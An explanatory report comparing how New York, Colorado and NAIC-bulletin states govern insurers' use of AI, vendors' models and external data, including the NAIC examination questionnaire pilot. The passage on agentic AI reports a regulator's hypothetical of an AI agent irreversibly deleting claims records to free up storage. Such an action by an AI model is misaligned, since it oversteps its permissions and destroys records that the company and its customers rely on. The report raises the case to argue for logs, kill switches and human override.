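All three instruments leave the insurer responsible for the data and models it buys. DFS is the most explicit about what this rules out. An insurer may not rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a product complies with the law, or on the fact that the product is proprietary. It must understand the tool. It also needs written standards for acquiring and using vendor products, and procedures for reporting wrong information to the vendor and correcting it in its own systems. Mayer Brown reports that DFS declined to relax its vendor requirements after comments.

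New York's Department of Financial Services added two contract terms to the final letter, which Alvarez and colleagues trace to the Model Bulletin. Where such terms are "appropriate and available", the contract should let the insurer audit the vendor or receive a qualified auditor's report, and should require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. That qualification matters because a vendor with many customers can refuse the terms. An insurer that fails to get them has not necessarily fallen short of the letter, but it still has to understand the product with less information.

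The Model Bulletin also covers an insurer's due diligence on vendors and their products, and whether the insurer carries out the audits its contracts allow. Examiners may ask to see those contracts, including the terms on warranties, data sourcing and intellectual property.

Colorado requires an insurer to document how it selects and oversees vendors and to produce whatever the Division needs to check compliance, but it does not prescribe contract terms. Vendors may send documents directly to the Division, which helps when a vendor will show its formula to a regulator but not to the insurer. The draft amendments would have required insurers to evaluate whether data and models were being used as intended, but the final rule omits this requirement, according to Debevoise.

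### What customers learn

In New York, an insurer that refuses or limits coverage, or charges a different rate, must give the customer its specific reasons. If it used AI or external data, the notice should identify the source of the information behind the decision, disclose whether the insurer uses AI systems and outside data, and explain how to request the specific data. Mayer Brown notes that omitting these details could be an unfair trade practice, and that a vendor's trade secrets do not excuse a vague answer.

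Mayer Brown and Alvarez and colleagues describe the disclosures as following an adverse decision, while Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024) also describes an upfront disclosure that the insurer uses AI or external data. An insurer can satisfy both readings by disclosing at application and again after an adverse decision.

New York has further rules for *accelerated underwriting*, a faster route to approval that relies on external data or AI. Insurers must state the criteria for this route prominently in their advertising and application materials. If an applicant does not qualify, the insurer must explain why within 15 days and offer a way to check the data for accuracy. It should continue with traditional underwriting in the meantime, so an applicant whose data is wrong may still get the policy after a delay.

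Colorado's requirement is more flexible. After an adverse decision based on external data, insurers must give the customer the "information necessary to take meaningful action", and they can use their existing grievance and appeal procedures. Faegre Drinker reports that the Division dropped proposals to require a clear explanation of how the data had affected the decision and a process for correcting the data.

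Under the Model Bulletin, an AIS Program should include telling affected consumers that AI systems are in use and giving them access to "appropriate levels of information" for the stage of the insurance process. This notice does not depend on an adverse decision, but the NAIC leaves its content almost entirely to the insurer.

### One telematics score in three states

Suppose a car insurer operates in New York, Colorado and Illinois and bases its premiums partly on a vendor's telematics score. A phone app records speed, braking and time of day on each trip, and the vendor's model uses this data to score each customer from 1 to 100.

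Illinois issued its version of the Model Bulletin in March 2024. HeplerBroom's *Navigating Regulatory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* advises insurers there to develop an AI program, set strict protocols for vendors and prepare for oversight by the state insurance department. A telematics score counts as external data in Colorado and very probably in New York, whose exemption for motor vehicle reports does not cover telematics.

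| | New York | Colorado | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | Proxy assessment and fairness tests; description of the score and its inputs; policies approved yearly; vendor standards; error-correction procedures; complaint records | All components for auto insurers, including an inventory entry with the score's version, purpose and outputs, and records of vendor selection and oversight | AIS Program that covers the score; vendor due diligence and contract; validation and drift records |
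| **File** | No routine AI report; documents on request | Signed report of up to ten pages every July 1, or a corrective action plan with it if the officer cannot attest | No routine AI report; documents on request |
| **Tell customers** | Specific reasons for a higher rate, source of the data, use of AI and outside data, right to request the data | Information needed to take meaningful action after an adverse decision | That an AI system is in use, with information suited to the stage |

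Each state's ordinary rate-filing rules also apply. Colorado did not publish instructions for auto insurers' first progress report until November 14, 2025, about two weeks before the report was due, according to AAIS's *Compliance Alerts*, a notice service for insurers.

Suppose the app recorded hard braking while the customer was a passenger in a taxi, and the premium went up. In New York, the insurer has to identify the telematics data as a source of the increase, let the customer request the trip data, report the error to the vendor and correct its own records. In Colorado, it has to give the customer enough information to challenge the increase, but the regulation does not specify a correction process. In Illinois, the insurer's program should address data quality, and the customer should at least know that an AI system was involved, but how much more the customer learns depends on the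 insurer.

If a vendor refuses to tell the insurer how its driving score weighs braking against speed, the vendor can send the formula directly to the Colorado Division of Insurance. That would not be enough in New York, where the insurer itself must understand the score and explain any premium increase based on it.

### Cost and smaller insurers

The law firm Faegre Drinker predicted "a significant compliance lift" for Colorado's auto and health insurers, and another firm, Debevoise, warned that New York's testing may require significant investment. DFS accepts that no single approach suits every insurer, which gives smaller companies some flexibility in how they comply.

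The sharpest complaints came when the NAIC proposed to regulate vendors directly. A December 2025 draft would have required vendors in all lines of insurance to register with state departments before insurers could use their data or models in pricing, claims and other functions that directly affect consumers. ACLI's *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026), a comment letter, argued that small insurers have less leverage to persuade a vendor to register and could have fewer products to choose from. The American InsurTech Council, which represents insurers and technology startups, wrote that fixed compliance costs would drive out small vendors and so hurt small and mid-sized insurers, but neither letter estimated the costs.

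Regulators replied at a meeting on February 26, 2026, recorded in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the group, said the draft required registration rather than a full license, and that vendors would not have to submit every model and data set. Nicole Crockett of Florida said the group did not intend to disturb the market. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, hoped registration would make vendors' tools available to small companies too. A consumer representative, Eric Ellsworth, compared registration to the forms vendors already fill out for new clients.

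The group then made considerable concessions. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), a draft dated July 8, makes registration voluntary and covers only property and casualty pricing and underwriting. Vendors would register once, in an NAIC-run registry for all states, and commit to answering regulators' questions within set times. This would reduce the cost of dealing with 50 departments separately.

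It does less to give insurers leverage over vendors. Insurers would still have to secure access to a vendor's information by contract, and if the vendor failed to answer a regulator, the state could forbid insurers to use its product. A small auto insurer could lose its telematics score because the vendor refused to answer, even if the insurer had no power to make it respond.

The group discussed the draft on August 12 but did not adopt it, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The group aimed to have a version ready for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, *NAIC Report*, 2026). That meeting is scheduled for November 14–17 in Dallas (*NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting*, 2026).

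## Which states follow which approach, and are they converging?

As of May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Model Bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own texts, and the other 22 states were on neither list. State regulators increasingly expect the same kind of governance, and many now want to ask insurers the same questions in examinations, but they have not agreed on a fairness test.

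### The adopters

| Period | Adopters of the Model Bulletin |
|---|---|
| **January–March 2024** | Alaska (Feb. 1), New Hampshire (Feb. 20), Nevada (Feb. 23), Connecticut (Feb. 26), Vermont (March 12), Illinois (March 13), Rhode Island (March 15) |
| **April–June 2024** | Pennsylvania (April 6), Kentucky (April 16), Maryland (April 22), Washington (April 22), District of Columbia (May 21), Nebraska (June 11) |
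| **July–September 2024** | Virginia (July 22), Arkansas (July 31), Michigan (Aug. 7), West Virginia (Aug. 9) |
| **October–December 2024** | Iowa (Nov. 7), Oklahoma (Nov. 14), Massachusetts (Dec. 9), North Carolina (Dec. 18) |
| **2025** | Delaware (Feb. 5), New Jersey (Feb. 11), Wisconsin (March 18), Hawaii (Dec. 10) |

Adoption slowed sharply after the first year. Twenty-one of the 25 departments acted in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. In August, *NAIC summer 2026* (Ross, 2026), a report for S&P Global, gave the total as "at least half" of the states, which suggests little change since May.

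The four most populous states, California, Texas, Florida and New York, are missing from the table, so the bulletin covers a smaller share of the insurance market than of the states. But an insurer that sells nationwide needs an AIS Program for the adopting states, and will probably find it simplest to run one program everywhere.

The NAIC cautions that its map does not show whether a state's text contains every element of the model. The form also varies, with Hawaii's commissioner issuing a memorandum, Virginia's regulator an administrative letter and Washington's a "technical assistance advisory". The 22 states on neither list include Florida, Georgia and Ohio. Insurers there must still follow general bans on unfair discrimination, but the state insurance departments have not explained how the bans apply to AI.

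### States that went their own way

Texas's September 2020 bulletin reminds insurers that they are responsible for the accuracy of data they get from third parties. California's June 2022 bulletin responds to allegations of racial bias and unfair discrimination in insurers' marketing, rating, underwriting and claims practices. Both predate the Model Bulletin, and neither state has replaced its text with the NAIC's.

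California's insurance department is considering whether to add consumer safeguards, transparency standards or guidance on AI. To inform that decision, it has sent insurers a survey, due December 30, 2026, about how they use and govern AI, what role vendors play and how AI affects their operations. It has also scheduled a public workshop for December 15, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

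No other state on the NAIC's list has a text modeled on New York's three-step assessment or Colorado's statute. The most likely reason is that a bulletin takes less effort, since a commissioner can issue one alone, while Colorado's approach required a vote of the legislature and then years of rulemaking. A state that copied Colorado today would also get a governance rule without a finished fairness test, because Colorado's test is still a draft.

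Of the states that adopted the NAIC Model Bulletin, Connecticut is most clearly moving beyond it. Its own bulletin appears to add an annual certification by insurers based in the state. On December 4, Rodriguez (2026) reported that Connecticut had proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims. The Model Bulletin only encourages testing, so a requirement would bring Connecticut closer to New York. It would also cover claims, which New York's letter does not.

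Under the same proposal, insurers would need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. This matters most for *agentic AI*, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps themselves, such as approving a claim and sending the payment. At an August meeting of the NAIC's working group on AI, Connecticut's commissioner, Joshua Hershman, had asked how governance should differ between types of AI and levels of risk. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, replied that the stakes of a use should determine the controls, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). An agentic tool that makes narrowly defined changes to policies might need less governance than one that pays claims.

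Imsirovic had told the regulators that an insurer using agentic AI should be able to show tested permissions, logs of what the system did, a kill switch and a person with authority to override it. As an example of the risk, Nevada's representative, Gennady Stolyarov, said an employee can correct the mistake when a chatbot misinforms a customer, but a company may never recover if an AI agent irreversibly deletes its claims records to free up storage. Imsirovic said insurers' agentic systems were still mostly in early pilots.

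### A common set of examination questions

Examiners in states with the same bulletin may still ask very different questions about it. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, formerly called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, is a set of questionnaires meant to reduce that variation. Regulators can use it in market conduct examinations, financial examinations or a separate inquiry. The table follows version 5.0, the draft that the NAIC presented at the end of August 2026.

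| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| **A: Use of AI** | Number of AI systems and models in each area of the business, what they do, and an inventory of models with the risk of each |
| **B: AIS Program** | The program itself, with a narrative or checklist on governance, testing and vendors |
| **C: High-risk models** | Each model's purpose, type, development, risks and limitations |
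| **D: Data** | The types of data behind the models, with race and ethnicity among the types listed |

A regulator would normally start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses AI very little or only for low-risk purposes. Exhibit A covers the whole business, including investments, reserves and reinsurance, because the NAIC also wants to know whether AI could threaten an insurer's finances. The insurer separately counts models that directly affect consumers and models that have a material financial effect.

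For systems that affect consumers, the insurer explains in Exhibit B whether a human is in the loop, how staff find and correct errors, and whether it cut jobs when it introduced the system. It also explains how it assesses a system's autonomy and whether the system's actions can be reversed. According to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, version 5.0 added a question on how the insurer makes its models explainable.

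Two technical choices will affect how much regulators learn. The first is how to classify *generalized linear models*, a family of statistical formulas that insurers have long used in pricing, for example to relate a driver's age to the probability of an accident. Earlier drafts left this unsettled. Version 5.0 classes them as machine learning and gives them their own columns in Exhibit A, so an insurer that uses only conventional pricing formulas would have models to report. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the change as broadening the pilot's scope.

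The second is how insurers measure risk and materiality. Regulators want each model's *inherent risk*, its risk before any controls. If a model recommends denying claims, the insurer should not rate it low-risk just because an adjuster reviews the recommendations. But a regulator may let the insurer set its own threshold for which models are material enough to report, as long as the insurer explains the choice. A high threshold could leave out models that an examiner would want to see.

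### How the pilot worked

Twelve states began testing the supplement in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a standalone questionnaire. Each state could change the questions or add its own. According to *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, 2026), the pilot was to concentrate on insurers based in the participating states and on high-risk systems.

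Eight of the 12 had adopted the Model Bulletin. California and Colorado have their own texts, and Florida and Louisiana have neither. Examiners in Florida and Louisiana could therefore request an AIS Program even though their departments had never told insurers to have one. The draft states that its questions do not create new requirements, so an insurer could answer that it has no program, though few would want to tell an examiner that.

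The supplement also covers systems that use no external data, so a claims tool that falls outside Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 could still appear in Exhibit A.

New York did not join the pilot, although the NAIC's *Agenda* (2026) lists it as a member of the working group. DFS can request much the same information under its own examination powers, but insurers may have to prepare it in a different form.

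Industry groups objected to the pilot before it began. In the NAIC's *Combined Comments*, ACLI asked regulators to develop the tool more thoroughly first and complained of too little time to review version 2.0. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups also objected that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for the companies they chose. Version 5.0 addresses some of the likely burden by letting insurers submit an existing inventory in place of Exhibit A and letting regulators accept answers already given to another state if they are still current.

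The NAIC planned two more rounds of comment on the questionnaire, with version 7.0 up for adoption at its fall meeting in November 2026. Adoption would give states a common questionnaire, but they could modify it or choose not to use it. The largest difference between the states would remain, because regulators would learn how an insurer tests for unfair discrimination, but the questionnaire would not specify which test to run or what result is acceptable.

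An exchange at the August meeting gives some reason to think the questions are needed. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether insurers were starting to put their AI procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that most of what AM Best hears comes in conversation, and that insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is in the loop. AM Best does not collect this information systematically, so the reply is weak evidence of how many insurers have a written program, but it does suggest that some find it easier to describe their controls than to document them.

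### Whether the NAIC should write a model law

A model law would bind insurers once a state enacted it, unlike the bulletin or the supplement. At a September 2025 meeting, the NAIC's working group discussed next steps on a model law and heard about a proposed AI model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an organization of state lawmakers (NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report*, 2025). As of August 2026, the NAIC had not adopted a model law on AI.

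Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, is among the regulators arguing most openly for a model law. He told Ross that if insurance regulators don't act, "somebody else will fill that void", and that other state or federal bodies regulate insurance poorly. The main evidence for his argument comes from Colorado. In 2026 the state passed a general AI law that gives its attorney general broad authority over the use of AI, but the legislature exempted insurance because the commissioner already regulated insurers' AI under SB21-169. Conway said that insurers initially resisted that 2021 statute but were "exceptionally happy" to have it once the attorney general sought authority over AI, because it spared them a second regulator.

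This gives insurers a good reason to prefer their own regulator, but it depends on the regulator having authority under a statute. SB21-169 gave Colorado's commissioner powers that the legislature could point to when it wrote the exemption. A department that has only issued a bulletin would have a weaker case for an exemption. Colorado's exemption may also leave homeowners' insurers outside both the general AI law and Regulation 10-1-1, if it covers the whole insurance sector as Ross describes.

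Conway also cites the bulletin's adoption by half the states as a sign that regulators broadly agree on the need to act. Even if they do, they may disagree about a model law, which could create new duties.

Many companies and trade groups opposed that step when the working group took comments in the summer of 2025. According to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), they argued that existing laws, such as those on unfair trade practices, already apply to AI. They also said the group had limited capacity and should first find out how insurers use AI and where the law falls short. Several suggested it work on the evaluation tool instead. The pilot could supply some of that information, so the case for waiting will weaken as regulators collect results. A model law becomes easier to justify if examiners find harmful practices that existing law doesn't reach,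 but the bulletin and the supplement may be enough if they mostly find poor record-keeping.

A model law would not guarantee uniform rules either. The NAIC already has one on insurance data security, and 28 jurisdictions have passed versions of its section on reporting cyberattacks. Their requirements differ enough that the NAIC has proposed a single online portal with a form that covers all the variations, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). State versions of an AI model law could differ in the same way, particularly on fairness testing, where states agree least.

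### Federal pre-emption

Congress could also overrule the states. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so while Congress had stalled (Levy, 2026, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*). On June 4, 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating the development of AI (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*).

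A federal ban on state rules for AI development might not affect most insurance rules, because the three instruments mainly govern how insurers use AI. Development and use would be harder to separate for an insurer that builds its own models, since testing and documentation rules affect how it develops them. The McCarran-Ferguson Act also protects state insurance rules, so a general federal AI statute that did not mention insurance would probably leave them in place.
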